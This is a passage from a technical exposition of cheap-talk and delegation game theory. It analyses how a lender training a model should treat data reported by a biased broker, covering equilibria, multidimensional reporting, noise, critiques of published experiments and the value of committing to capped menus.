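The broker's lack of credibility therefore hurts him. With two intervals at b = 0.1, the lender deploys 0.15 with probability 0.3 and 0.65 with probability 0.7, which averages 0.5, the same as the average true weight. The broker's bias makes the deployed weight less accurate without raising its average, and he dislikes inaccuracy as much as the lender does. A promise to be honest would not help, because if the lender believed it, the broker would add b to the true weight in his first report.

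### How the result depends on the prior and the bias

The limit of 1/4 is specific to the uniform prior. For any continuous prior that gives some probability to every part of the range from 0 to 1, Aryal and colleagues prove that an influential equilibrium exists exactly when a single cutpoint can satisfy the indifference condition. A learner can therefore find out whether reports can have any influence by checking only for an equilibrium with two intervals.

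The answer can change substantially with the prior. If the probability density of the true weight falls linearly to zero at w* = 1, the average true weight is 1/3 and the same test gives a limit of 1/6. If the density instead rises linearly from zero at w* = 0, the average is 2/3 and the limit is 1/3. A broker with a bias of 0.2 can therefore influence the lender under the rising prior but not under the falling one.

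Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a real learner may be able to estimate the prior only partially from past interactions, and that data providers may hold different beliefs about the learner's model. Estimating the prior may be even harder if the lender's past interactions consist of earlier reports from biased brokers, because the lender can learn from these how often w* fell in each interval but not how it was distributed within them. For that, the lender would need another source, such as repayment records for loans it has already made.

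The lender must also know b, because overestimating the bias can increase its loss. Suppose the bias is 0.1 but the lender believes it is 0.2, and the broker knows this. The lender deploys 0.05 or 0.55, the broker switches to the high report at a true weight of 0.2, and the lender's expected loss is about 0.046 instead of 0.031. A lender who believed the bias was 0.25 or more would ignore the report and lose 0.083.

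Underestimating the bias can help the lender. If the true bias is 0.2 but the lender believes it is 0.1, the lender again loses about 0.046, compared with 0.061 in the equilibrium where it knows the true bias. Like a commitment, the mistake keeps the lender to responses it would otherwise abandon. But the advantage might not last. The true weights behind high reports would average 0.60 while the lender kept deploying 0.65, and a lender who eventually saw the true data would notice the difference.

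The cap on the number of intervals also depends on the bias always having the same direction. *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) points out that when the sender wants more than the receiver in some cases and less in others, equilibria with any number of distinct responses can exist. This may apply to a broker who counts one applicant's errors twice, since he wants higher weights than the lender for some datasets and lower ones for others. Near the values where the two agree, he has little reason to exaggerate, and the intervals can be very short. The fixed shift is therefore a rather pessimistic model of a provider who only weighs errors differently.

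### Which equilibrium the parties reach

Even when the parties know both the prior and the bias, there are three equilibria at b = 0.05, with one, two or three intervals, and the definition of equilibrium doesn't favor any of them. Applied work usually assumes the one with the most intervals. Crawford and Sobel justify this choice on the grounds that, under further assumptions, both parties prefer it before the sender learns the private number. Sobel (2007), in *Cheap Talk*, gives the main condition, which is that when the bottom of the range is fixed and the first cutpoint moves up, all the cutpoints that follow from it must move up too. Under this condition, there is exactly one equilibrium for each possible number of intervals, and both parties' expected utility rises with the number. The uniform prior with squared loss meets the condition.

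Economists often call the equilibrium with the most intervals the "most informative", but Chen and colleagues consider the label misleading, because adding responses typically does not just subdivide the existing intervals. At b = 0.05, the two-interval equilibrium has its cutpoint at 0.4, so the lender can tell a true weight of 0.38 from one of 0.42. In the three-interval equilibrium it cannot, because both weights lie in the interval from 0.13 to 0.47. Aryal and colleagues say the provider prefers more intervals because a finer partition reduces uncertainty, but this explanation does not quite apply to partitions that cut the range in different places. Their algorithm for general priors does not depend on it, because the algorithm computes the expected loss for each equilibrium partition it finds and keeps the partition with the lowest loss.

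Chen and colleagues also object to the justification itself. Before the data are known, both parties may prefer more intervals, but the broker already knows the data when he reports, and brokers with different true weights disagree about which equilibrium is best. At b = 0.1, a broker with a true weight of 0.4 wants 0.5, which is what the lender deploys under babbling, but he gets 0.65 in the two-interval equilibrium. Every broker with a true weight between 0.225 and 0.475 would rather the lender ignored him, which is a quarter of cases under the uniform prior.

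Game theorists often reject an implausible equilibrium by asking how the receiver should interpret an unexpected message. This does not rule out babbling, because the broker can babble by choosing at random among all possible reports, which leaves none unexpected. Farrell proposed a test that assumes some unused message is always available. If the broker announces that w* lies in a certain range, and exactly the brokers in that range would gain if the lender believed it, then the lender should believe it. At b = 0.1, the two-interval equilibrium fails this test because a broker could announce that w* is above 0.633. A lender who believed this would deploy about 0.817, the midpoint of that range, and exactly the brokers above 0.633 would prefer that to 0.65. Babbling fails the test too. Chen and colleagues note that with a uniform prior and squared loss, no equilibrium passes whenever there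 is more than one, so the test is too strict to be much use.

Chen and colleagues propose a weaker condition, *no incentive to separate*. It requires that a sender with the lowest possible value does at least as well in equilibrium as he would if he could prove that value to the receiver. The broker's lowest value is w* = 0. If he could prove it, the lender would deploy 0, which misses the broker's target by b. With b = 0.05, the lender deploys 0.5 under babbling and 0.2 in the two-interval equilibrium. These are 0.45 and 0.15 above the broker's target, so he would rather prove his value. In the three-interval equilibrium the lender deploys 0.067, only 0.017 above the target, so the broker does better than he would by proving his value. Chen and colleagues prove that, under the regularity condition on cutpoints, only the equilibrium with the most intervals satisfies no incentive to separate.

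Real parties might satisfy this condition because a provider who wants high weights may well be able to prove that the true weight is no higher than it is, since nobody else would want to imitate him. Chen and colleagues also consider small departures from pure cheap talk. In one version, there is a slight chance that the sender is honest and a slight chance that the receiver is naive. In another, lying carries a small penalty, which is realistic if, as Kartik (2003) observes in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, people typically communicate through several channels and cannot misrepresent things in all of them without penalty. As these departures shrink to nothing, the remaining equilibria satisfy the condition, provided that higher true values never lead to lower reports (and, with lying penalties, that the receiver never responds to a higher report with a lower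 action). Without such an assumption, the argument from honest and naive players fails, and in a version with finitely many values and reports, any cheap-talk equilibrium can survive as the limit.

Gordon and colleagues make a similar assumption from the start. They suppose that both parties agree on how to rank reports from low to high, that higher true values never lead to lower reports, and that higher reports never lead to lower responses. Each party then repeatedly chooses its best reply to the other's previous move. Take b = 0.1 and two reports, and suppose the broker starts by switching from "low" to "high" at a true weight of 0.5. The lender deploys 0.25 after "low" and 0.75 after "high". The broker's best reply is to switch at 0.4, the lender replies with 0.2 or 0.7, and the broker then moves to 0.35. Each round halves the distance between the broker's switching point and 0.3. The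 process therefore settles on the two-interval equilibrium, whereas exaggeration and discounting escalated without end when the parties used fixed amounts.

The process also leads away from babbling. If every broker sends "high", the lender deploys 0.5 after that report. Given the agreed order, the lender must attribute an unexpected "low" to the bottom of the range, so it would deploy 0. Brokers with true weights below 0.15 then prefer to send "low", and communication begins. Gordon and colleagues prove that the process converges to the equilibrium with the most intervals from any starting point if there are enough reports and only one equilibrium meets Chen and colleagues' condition. If more than one meets it, the outcome can depend on where the parties start. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026) reports that, when there is no conflict, small deviations from babbling raise the payoff, so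 a reinforcement learning algorithm that starts there moves away from it.

Assuming an agreed order is restrictive when reports are arbitrary words, but datasets can naturally be ordered by the income weight that ERM would fit to each. The assumption then requires only that the lender never respond to a dataset supporting a higher weight by choosing a lower one. Gordon and colleagues find that a sender with an upward bias then uses only the highest reports available, however many there are. The lender should therefore expect even a broker with a low true weight to send a dataset from near the top of the order, and has to interpret it by its position among the few datasets that brokers actually send.

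## Reports that cannot be checked: many parameters and noisy training

A broker whose bias is too large cannot tell the lender anything it can believe when there is only one weight, but he often can when there are two, because the lender may be able to trust his report of which weight should be larger even if it cannot trust what he says about the size of either.

Suppose each weight is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the other, and the broker wants both to be higher by the same amount B. He reports either "income matters more" or "credit score matters more". A lender who believes him deploys the average of the true weights that fit the report, which is (2/3, 1/3) or (1/3, 2/3) respectively. Both pairs add up to 1, so neither report raises the weights more overall, and he does best by naming the weight that really is larger. This holds for any B, even 10.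 The lender's expected loss, now the sum of the squared errors in the two weights, falls from 0.167 without a report to 0.111 with one.

*Comparative cheap talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2007) gives general conditions under which an expert can credibly rank several issues. A ranking limits exaggeration because the expert can only move one issue up by moving another down.

### Conflict along one direction, agreement in the rest

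Rankings are a special case. Let u and v be two pairs of weights that the lender might deploy. Under the simplified loss, the broker prefers v to u when

(v − u)·(w* + b − (u + v)/2) > 0,

where the dot means that one multiplies matching entries and adds the products. The bias affects this comparison only through (v − u)·b. If u and v differ at right angles to b, that product is zero, and the broker prefers whichever of the two the lender would prefer if it knew the data. The parties disagree along b and agree in every direction at right angles to it. A model with d weights therefore has one direction of conflict and d − 1 of agreement.

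Kazıklı, Gezici and Yüksel (2021), in *Signaling Games in Multiple Dimensions*, show that any two responses in an equilibrium must satisfy

2|(v − u)·b| ≤ ‖v − u‖².

Responses that differ only along b must be separated by at least twice the length of b, as in the one-parameter case. Responses that differ at right angles to b can be arbitrarily close, so the broker may be able to reveal exact values in those directions.

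### Why symmetry preserves some information

Aryal and colleagues prove that with two or more weights an influential equilibrium exists for every b, however large, if the prior is spherically symmetric, has a finite mean w̄, and does not put all its probability on one point. A prior is spherically symmetric if the probability of a set of weights depends only on its distance from w̄. Examples are a uniform distribution over a disc and a normal distribution with equal variances and no correlations.

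The proof constructs an equilibrium with two reports, using a unit vector v at right angles to b. The broker reports "plus" if v·(w* − w̄) is at least zero and "minus" otherwise. By symmetry, the true weights average w̄ + αv after "plus" and w̄ − αv after "minus", for some positive α, and the lender deploys these averages. Their midpoint is w̄, so by the formula above the broker prefers the "plus" response when v·(w* + b − w̄) is positive. Since v·b is zero, this condition reduces to v·(w* − w̄) being positive, which matches his reporting rule.

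If the prior is uniform over a disc, these two reports reduce the lender's expected loss by about 36%, whatever the bias. The broker can instead halve the loss by revealing his exact position along v. With d parameters and a spherically symmetric prior, revealing every component of his position perpendicular to b leaves 1/d of the original loss, or about 2% for a model with 47 parameters.

### Splitting a hypothesis in two

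Aryal and colleagues give an example in which the true weights are (0.6, 0.4) and the bias is (0.3, 0.1). Dividing b by its length, which is √0.1 or about 0.32, gives the unit vector b̂ = (3, 1)/√10. The *conflict coordinate* s is the position of the true weights along b̂:

s = b̂·w* = (3 × 0.6 + 0.4)/√10 ≈ 0.70.

The conflict part of the hypothesis is s times b̂, or (0.66, 0.22). Subtracting it from the true weights leaves the *agreement component*

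z = (0.6, 0.4) − (0.66, 0.22) = (−0.06, 0.18),

which is at right angles to b, since −0.06 × 0.3 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0. The lender can thus potentially believe the broker when he says that three times the credit weight minus the income weight is 0.6, but not when he says that three times the income weight plus the credit weight is 2.2. The credible topic is neither weight by itself. As *Communicating About Endogenous Issues* (2026) observes of this literature, the directions along which information gets through are often a product of the equilibrium.

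Aryal and colleagues assume that s and z are independent under the prior. Any one-parameter equilibrium for s, with the length of b as the bias, then extends to an equilibrium of the whole problem in which the broker reveals z exactly. To see why, suppose he reports z′ and the lender responds with position m along b̂. Write β for the length of b. The broker's loss is

(m − s − β)² + ‖z′ − z‖².

The second term is smallest when z′ = z. Because of independence, the lender's choice of m does not depend on z′, so lying about z cannot improve the first term. The broker therefore tells the truth about z and reports only an interval for s.

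Suppose s is uniform between 0 and 1. A bias of 0.32 exceeds the limit of 1/4, so the lender learns nothing about s and sets s to 0.5. It then adds the true z and deploys about (0.41, 0.34), while the broker wanted (0.9, 0.5). If the bias were (0.09, 0.03), the broker could also tell the lender whether s is above 0.31, and the lender would deploy about (0.56, 0.39).

The paper is inconsistent about what the broker sends. In the proof, each report specifies z and an interval for s, but the formula that accompanies the algorithm in the main text specifies only the interval. Under that formula, datasets that fit (0.7, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) would be the same report, since both have the same s. A lender using this formula would learn nothing about z, and with the bias of (0.3, 0.1) would learn nothing at all. Only the version in the proof supports the theorem. With the smaller bias, the broker could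 send a dataset that fits (0.3, 0.3), which has the true z and an s of 0.38, in the same interval as the true s.

*Quadratic Multi-Dimensional Signaling Games and Affine Equilibria* (2015) already contained a simple version of the split, in which the bias affects only one coordinate and the prior is uniform over a cube. The sender reveals all the other coordinates in full, and reveals nothing about the biased one if the bias exceeds 1/4.

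### When the agreement part leaks

Even if the income weight and the credit weight are independent, s and z can still be dependent, because each is a mixture of both weights. Kazıklı and colleagues show that z can be revealed exactly without full independence, as long as the average of s is the same for every value of z.

If the average of s changes with z, a report about z also affects the lender's response along b. For example, suppose z is a single number, its position along the agreement direction, and the average of s rises by 0.5 for each unit of z. A lender who hears a higher z then also raises the weights along b, which the broker likes. If the lender took reports at face value, a broker with b = (0.3, 0.1) would overstate z by about 0.13 on average. He would accept some error in z to get more of the shift he wants, so revealing z exactly is no longer an equilibrium.

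The conditions for avoiding this are strict. Kazıklı and colleagues study two independent weights with the same distribution, and ask when an equilibrium exists in which the sender reveals one fixed linear combination of them. If the two biases are equal, as in (0.1, 0.1), the distribution must be symmetric about its mean, so uniform weights work. For example, when the credit weight exceeds the income weight by 0.4, the broker can report that difference, and the lender deploys (0.3, 0.7). If the biases differ in size and neither is zero, as in (0.3, 0.1), only a normal distribution works. For correlated normal weights with equal variances, the paper's sufficient condition allows any correlation when the bias is (0.1, 0.1) but none when it is (0.3, 0.1).

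In the 2004 working paper *Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, Levy and Razin used this kind of leakage to argue that extra dimensions do not restore communication when the conflict is large. When the bias is very large, the sender cares almost only about how far the response goes along b. Two responses can then coexist only if they go almost equally far along b, because otherwise every sender would choose the one that goes farther. If reports about z change the receiver's estimate of s, the responses differ in how far they go along b. They concluded that with a large enough conflict, influential equilibria exist only by coincidence, and a small change in the prior or in the direction of b would destroy them.

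The published version, Levy and Razin's *On the Limits of Communication in Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (2007), claims only that leakage bounds communication. Its supplement extends the bound to preferences like the broker's. If the average of s crosses its overall mean k times as z varies, then for a large enough bias, at most k responses account for almost all outcomes. If the average of s rises steadily with z, it crosses once, and the lender almost always deploys the same weights.

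The weaker claim seems to be right. Kazıklı and colleagues cite a 2019 proof by Sémirat that, with a uniform prior in two dimensions, an informative equilibrium with two reports exists for every bias vector. If so, these equilibria do not depend on a coincidence in the direction of b. The working paper's argument assumes that a sender at the midpoint between two responses is indifferent between them. This is exactly true only if the difference between the responses is perpendicular to b. When the bias is huge, even a tiny difference along b can move the point of indifference far from the midpoint. The bound in the supplement does not depend on this assumption.

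A symmetric prior therefore guarantees the lender some information, and exact independence guarantees a great deal, but an arbitrary prior guarantees none. The lender also has to know which directions are free of conflict, and this depends on the loss as well as on b. With the three applicants from the original example and the true squared loss, the agreement direction for b = (0.3, 0.1) is (−5, 7) rather than (−1, 3). If the applicants' features are private, the lender does not know this direction.

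A small mistake about the direction of the bias does limited damage. Suppose the lender believes that the bias points along (3, 1) when it is really (0.1, 0.1). A broker who knows of the mistake will overstate the supposed agreement coordinate by 0.06, the part of his bias that lies along that coordinate. A second provider with a different bias might supply information that the first conceals.

### Finding the best set of reports

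With one weight, a computer can search through ordered intervals, but hypotheses with several weights have no natural order. Each report in an equilibrium corresponds to a region with flat sides, but the regions can fit together in many ways.

Aryal and colleagues prove that the broker's best equilibrium with at most k reports is hard to find, by reduction from planar *k-means*, the problem of dividing points on a plane into at most k clusters to minimize the total squared distance from each point to its cluster's average. The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. To turn it into a reporting problem, they place the points in three dimensions with a third coordinate of zero, make each point an equally likely true hypothesis, and set b = (0, 0, 1). If the broker reports only which cluster contains the true point, the lender deploys the cluster's average.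 The broker's loss is then the squared distance from the true point to that average, plus 1, because the average's third coordinate is always zero. In an optimal clustering, each point is closest to its own cluster's average, so the broker has no reason to misreport. An algorithm that found the broker's best equilibrium with at most k reports would therefore solve k-means.

The theorem depends on the limit of k reports. Without it, the broker could name the exact point, since all the possible hypotheses differ only in directions on which the parties agree. His loss would then be 1, the lowest possible, without any search. The theorem therefore shows that it is hard to make the best use of a limited number of reports, but does not establish how hard the problem is when reports are unrestricted, as in ordinary cheap talk.

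Aryal and colleagues also show that computing the exact probability of a region can be intractable in many dimensions, even under a uniform prior, because it requires finding the volume of a many-sided shape. A lender could still estimate the probability by sampling.

### Noise between the report and the model

So far the lender has received exactly what the broker sent. In practice, random steps in training or noise added for privacy can make a learner behave as if it had trained on slightly different data. Aryal and colleagues model this with one parameter and a finite list of possible true weights. The broker sends a number between 0 and 1, and the lender receives that number plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ.

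Without noise, all the brokers in an interval send equivalent reports. With noise, Aryal and colleagues prove that brokers with different true weights can send the same report only at 0 or 1, provided that the equilibrium is influential and higher true weights never lead to lower reports. Suppose two such brokers both sent 0.6. The lender responds to higher reports with higher weights, and the broker with the higher true weight gains more from a slight increase. So if 0.6 were the best report for one broker, the other would prefer a different one. This argument fails at the endpoints because a broker at 1 cannot report a higher number and a broker at 0 cannot report a lower one.

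They completely solve the case where there are two possible true weights and the bias is half the gap between them. If the higher weight has a probability of 0.7, a broker with that weight reports 1, and a broker with the lower weight reports about 1 − 1.3σ. That is 0.74 when σ is 0.2 and 0.87 when σ is 0.1. The two reports are 1.3 standard deviations apart unless σ is so large that the lower report reaches 0. The lender would therefore learn nothing more if the noise were halved, because the broker would move his lower report closer to 1.

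Noise can also make honesty possible, because it leads the lender to deploy a higher weight after a low report. Suppose the true weight is 0 with probability 0.2 and 1 with probability 0.8, and the bias is 0.6. Without noise, a lender who believed the reports would deploy 0 after "low" and 1 after "high". A broker with a true weight of 0 would want 0.6, which is closer to 1, so he would lie. Now suppose that a fault swaps "low" and "high" 10% of the time. A lender who expects honesty deploys about 0.31 after receiving "low" and 0.97 after "high", since either report might be wrong. The broker's target of 0.6 is now closer to the response to "low", so he tells the truth. The lender's expected loss falls from 0.160 under babbling, the only outcome without noise, to 0.075.

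Aryal and colleagues apply the noise model to many parameters by assuming that noise affects only the conflict coordinate and that the lender receives z exactly. This simplifies the mathematics, but training noise would normally affect every parameter.

### The experiments

Aryal and colleagues tested their algorithms on four public datasets on credit approval (690 records), law school graduates' bar exam results (22,407), census incomes (32,561) and risk scores for loans on the Prosper platform (84,853). Each learner was either a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates classes with a weighted sum of features, or a small two-layer neural network.

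For the prior, they resampled each dataset 50 times, trained a model on each sample, and treated the 50 models as the possible true hypotheses. They chose the direction of b at random. They varied the length of b from 0.005 to 0.10 without noise in one set of runs, then fixed it at 0.05 and varied σ over the same range in the other. The gain is the provider's utility with strategic reports minus its utility when the learner ignores the report. The table shows the gain multiplied by 1,000, and the win rate is the share of trials with a positive gain.

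| Model | Dataset | Gain, varying bias | Win rate | Gain, varying noise | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | Credit Approval | 21.1 | 1.00 | 5.9 | 0.88 |
| SVM | Census | 0.6 | 0.67 | −3.3 | 0.00 |
| SVM | School Admission | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.0 | 0.50 |
| SVM | Prosper Loan | 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.8 | 0.88 |
| Network | Credit Approval | 3.0 | 0.75 | 4.4 | 0.88 |
| Network | Census | 4.1 | 0.67 | −11.2 | 0.12 |
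| Network | School Admission | 6.0 | 0.75 | 4.7 | 0.50 |
| Network | Prosper Loan | 23.3 | 0.83 | 59.9 | 0.50 |

Without noise, the average gain was positive in all eight settings, but it exceeded its standard deviation only for the SVM on Credit Approval. The largest average gain under noise was 59.9, with a standard deviation of 273.4 and a win rate of only one half. On Census, strategic reporting under noise usually left the provider worse off than being ignored.

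The paper gives 12 trials per setting, from four levels of bias or noise and three splits of the data. The win rates without noise are consistent with 12 trials, but the win rates with noise include 0.88 and 0.12, which are not multiples of 1/12. They are 7/8 and 1/8, rounded. The average numbers of candidate equilibria in the appendix, such as 3.88 and 5.38, are also rounded multiples of 1/8, so the noise results probably come from eight runs per setting.

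Aryal and colleagues also checked how much a provider could gain by switching to another of the reports that the noiseless algorithm had produced. If the gain is zero, the result is an exact equilibrium; a positive gain is a violation. The gain was zero in 50 of 96 trials, but in only 13 of the 48 that used an SVM. The worst violation, 28.7, was on Census with the network, and they suggest that such violations explain the Census losses under noise. This is doubtful because the violations occurred in the runs without noise, where the average gains on Census were positive. The SVM on Credit Approval passed the check in only 2 of 12 trials and still had a win rate of 0.88 under noise.

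This kind of prior almost inevitably violates independence to some degree. Each of the 50 models has at least 47 parameters, so with a random bias direction each model will typically have its own value of z. Anyone who knows z then knows the model, and therefore s. The provider might not even need the split, because naming the true model is already an equilibrium if every two of the 50 models are at least twice the length of b apart. At the largest bias this distance is 0.2, and two networks with 6,443 parameters are that far apart if each parameter differs by 0.0025.

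It is also unclear whether distance between parameters measures anything a user of a neural network would care about. Two networks can have very different parameters and make identical predictions, for example if one has the same hidden units as the other in a different order. A random shift of the parameters poorly represents a commercial motive such as wanting higher loan scores.

The experiments compare strategic reporting only with a learner who ignores the report, not with one who trusts it. A learner who trained on the report as given would lose the squared length of b, which is at most 0.01 here. For the SVM on Credit Approval, the provider gained 0.021 on average, before multiplication by 1,000, when the learner took the report into account instead of ignoring it. In theory the learner's expected gain is the same, as in the one-parameter case. If so, this learner would have lost more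 by ignoring the report than by trusting it blindly.

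## What the learner gains by committing to a rule in advance

A lender that deploys whatever weight the reported data support loses b², because the broker then reports exactly w* + b. With one weight and a bias of 0.1, that loss is 0.010, about a third of the 0.031 it loses in the two-interval cheap-talk equilibrium. The lender would therefore do better to trust the report, but without commitment it can't credibly promise to do so. Once it has the report, it will want to subtract the bias, which restarts the cycle of exaggerating and discounting. Committing in advance lets the lender keep that promise, and it can reduce its loss further by also limiting what it will accept.

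### A committed rule is a menu

Suppose the lender announces a rule that assigns one weight to each dataset it might receive. The broker can send any dataset without penalty, and nobody checks it, so he sends one that produces the weight nearest to his target. The rule therefore amounts to a menu of hypotheses from which the broker picks, and two rules that can produce the same set of weights have the same outcome, however differently they process the data.

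Economists call such a menu a *delegation set*. Ball and Gao (2023) note in *Benefiting from Bias* that offering one is equivalent to committing to a deterministic rule. Similarly, when payments cannot depend on what a biased expert does, contracting with him reduces to choosing a set of permitted decisions (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008, *Optimal delegation*).

Subtracting a known bias therefore gains the lender nothing, even if it commits to doing so, because the broker adds the same amount to his report. Commitment stops the escalation, but the lender still loses b². Halving the fitted weight or averaging it with 0.5 would fail in the same way, as long as the broker can send data extreme enough to compensate.

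An apparent exception arises when a limit on the labels prevents any dataset from fitting a weight above 1. Subtracting 0.1 then helps the lender, but only because it prevents the lender from deploying a weight above 0.9. Deploying the fitted weight, capped at 0.9, would work equally well.

### The best cap

Let c be the highest weight the lender will accept. A broker whose target is below c gets it, which costs the lender b². A broker with a higher target settles for c, which costs the lender (c − w*)². If the true weight is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the expected loss is

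(c − b)b² + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3.

The first term covers true weights below c − b, and the second adds up (c − w*)² over the rest. The derivative with respect to c is b² − (1 − c)², which is zero at c = 1 − b. The lender should therefore accept anything up to 1 − b, and its expected loss is then

b² − 4b³/3

for any b below 1/2. With b = 0.1 the cap is 0.9 and the loss is 0.0087. If the lender merely refused weights above 1, which no true dataset would support, it would lose 0.0093.

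Brokers who hit the cap of 0.9 have true weights between 0.8 and 1, which average 0.9. The cap is therefore the weight the lender would choose if it knew only that the broker had hit the cap. Ball and Gao state this condition for general priors. For example, if the density of the true weight falls linearly to zero at 1, high weights are rarer and the best cap for b = 0.1 drops to 0.8. A lender with some genuine data could set the menu more precisely.

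| Bias b | Ignoring the report | Best cheap-talk equilibrium | Plain trust | Best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.0087 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

When the bias b is small, nearly all of the improvement comes from trusting the broker rather than from the cap. The cap matters much more at b = 0.3, where cheap talk conveys nothing. There, a lender that trusts the report without a cap loses 0.090, which is worse than the 0.083 it would lose by ignoring the report. Accepting weights only up to 0.7 reduces the loss to 0.054. The broker stops being useful at b = 1/2, twice the limit for cheap talk.

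The broker gains from the lender's commitment too. His expected loss under the best cap is 8b³/3, or 0.003 at b = 0.1, compared with 0.041 in the two-interval equilibrium.

Mistakes about the bias also raise the loss less under the cap than under cheap talk. Suppose the bias is 0.1 but the lender believes it is 0.2 and sets the cap at 0.8. Its loss rises from 0.0087 to 0.010, the same loss as under plain trust. Under cheap talk, the same mistake raises the loss from 0.031 to 0.046.

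### Delegating or communicating

According to Ball and Gao, Holmström introduced the delegation problem in 1977 and proved that an interval is the best menu when the prior is uniform, losses are quadratic and the bias is constant. In *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, Anesi and Seidmann (2009) describe the problem as a cheap-talk game in which the receiver moves first and commits to its responses. They credit Melumad and Shibano (1991) with showing that no other mechanism improves on the best menu, and cite later proofs that lotteries over decisions don't help in Holmström's setting either.

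Plain trust amounts to letting the broker choose the weight himself. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares such full delegation with communication and finds that the principal prefers to delegate unless the conflict of interest is too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. In the loan example, the two-interval equilibrium gives the lender a loss of b² + 1/48, compared with b² from trusting the broker. Equilibria with more intervals also give a loss above b². Trust also beats ignoring the report whenever b² is smaller than the variance of the true weight, which under the uniform prior means a bias below about 0.29.

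Dessein also found that keeping a veto typically makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. A lender that can still reject the broker's choice has not fully committed, so the broker has to consider what the lender will infer from his proposal.

The lender is most tempted to break its commitment when the broker picks a weight below the cap, because it can then deduce the true weight exactly, by subtracting b, and would prefer to deploy that. It could remove the temptation by letting the broker enter a weight directly into the scoring system, up to the cap, and never looking at the data. If the lender looks at the data and corrects the weight even occasionally, later brokers will take this into account.

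A third party can partly replace commitment. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) compared arbitrators, whose recommendations bind both parties, with mediators, whose recommendations don't. They found that both should filter the information they pass on, but a mediator should also add noise to it. Direct talks between the parties do as well as mediation only if the conflict between them is small.

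### When the menu should have gaps

So far the lender has only removed high weights. It could also remove a range of width g from the middle of the menu, but under the uniform prior this increases its loss. Brokers with targets inside the gap move to the nearer edge, and as many move up as down. The average exaggeration therefore stays at b, but the extra variance adds g²/12 to the lender's average loss in those cases.

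If lower true weights are more common than higher ones, more brokers move down than up, which offsets some of the bias. A gap is worthwhile only if the density of true weights falls steeply. Ball and Gao rule out gaps when the bias is a constant b and the density never falls at a proportional rate of more than 1/b. With b = 0.1, the density would have to drop by about 10% for each 0.01 increase in the true weight before a gap could help.

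Gaps in the set of allowed weights are more useful when the provider reacts too weakly to the data. Suppose a cautious broker wants a weight of 0.4 when the true weight is 0 and 0.6 when it is 1, with his target rising linearly in between. If the lender lets him choose freely, the lender's loss is 0.053. If it offers only 0.25 and 0.75, he picks 0.75 exactly when the true weight is above 0.5, and the loss falls to 0.021. Ball and Gao report that Melumad and Shibano found a two-point menu to be best when the bias changes sharply enough with the data, and an interval when it does not.

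The best menu also depends on the prior. Anesi and Seidmann found that when the true values are finite in number, equally likely and evenly spaced, the best menu has a gap between every two decisions. If the true weight is 0, 1/2 or 1 and the bias is 0.3, the lender would ideally offer those three weights, but a broker with a true weight of 0 wants 0.3 and would pick 1/2. The best menu is about 0.03, 0.57 and 1.03. A broker at 0 is then indifferent between 0.03 and 0.57, and a broker at 1/2 is indifferent between 0.57 and 1.03, so each can choose the lower weight. The lender loses only 0.002, even though 1.03 is higher than any weight the data could justify. As the number of possible values grows, the best menu approaches Holmström's interval.

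Anesi and Seidmann also found that for intermediate biases the principal can do better with a less expert agent, and that this holds in Holmström's model too. With the uniform prior and a bias of 0.3, suppose the broker knows only whether the true weight is above or below 1/2. His target is 0.55 if it is below and 1.05 if it is above. If the lender offers 0.3 and 0.8, the broker is indifferent in the first case and can take 0.3, and in the second he takes 0.8. The lender loses 0.023, less than half of the 0.054 it loses with a fully informed broker. Coarse data helps the lender because it keeps the broker from exaggerating in small steps, as he could with detailed data. The lender might therefore prefer a broker who recorded income only in broad bands, provided he has nothing more detailed.

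If the broker has not yet gathered the data, the menu also affects how hard he works. In Ball and Gao's model, the agent's private effort determines the chance that he learns the truth. They show that for small biases, the best menu caps the agent's decision and leaves a gap around the decision he would make if he learned nothing.

For b = 0.1 and a uniform prior, an uninformed broker would choose 0.6. If the lender removes the weights between 0.5 and 0.7, an uninformed broker has to take one of the two edges, which raises his expected loss by 0.01. An informed broker seldom wants a weight in the gap, so the gap raises the lender's expected loss by less than 0.001 when the broker does the work. If the broker stays uninformed and takes 0.5, he chooses the same weight an uninformed lender would. An unbiased broker would be harder to motivate in this way, because a gap around his preferred weight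 also removes the lender's. Ball and Gao show that for a range of effort costs the principal prefers an agent with a small bias to one with none.

### When false data cost something

A rule is only a menu if the broker can send any dataset at no cost. Suppose instead that exaggerating the weight by x costs him kx², perhaps because larger lies need more forged payslips. If the lender subtracts d from the reported weight, the broker minimises

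(x − d − b)² + kx²,

which gives x = (b + d)/(1 + k). This exaggeration equals the lender's discount when d = b/k. With b = 0.1 and k = 0.5, the broker adds 0.2, the lender subtracts 0.2, and the lender deploys the true weight. Subtraction now works, even without commitment, because the cost of a larger lie eventually stops the escalation. But the broker wastes effort on a lie that deceives nobody. As k approaches zero the required exaggeration grows without limit, so any cap on the labels would eventually prevent this outcome.

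The lender also needs to know b and k. Suppose that brokers differ in how cheaply they can falsify data, and that each simply gains in proportion to the deployed weight. The lender raises the deployed weight by β for each unit of the reported one. A broker then exaggerates by βg, where g is higher for those who can lie more cheaply. The lender can subtract the average exaggeration but not the differences between brokers. If g is independent of the true weight and has the same variance V, the lender's expected loss is

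V[(1 − β)² + β⁴].

The first part is the loss from responding too little to the truth, and the second is the loss from responding to differences in dishonesty. The second part rises quickly because a higher β both rewards existing exaggeration and encourages more.

A lender without commitment takes the amount of exaggeration as given and chooses the best response to it, which settles at β = 0.68 with a loss of 0.32V. A lender that commits takes into account how its rule will change the reports, so it chooses β = 0.59 and loses 0.29V. The lower β makes the reports more reliable, so once they arrive the lender would like to raise β to 0.74. It has to keep β at 0.59 instead of using the data fully. Frankel and Kartik made the general argument for committing to underuse manipulable data in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2022).

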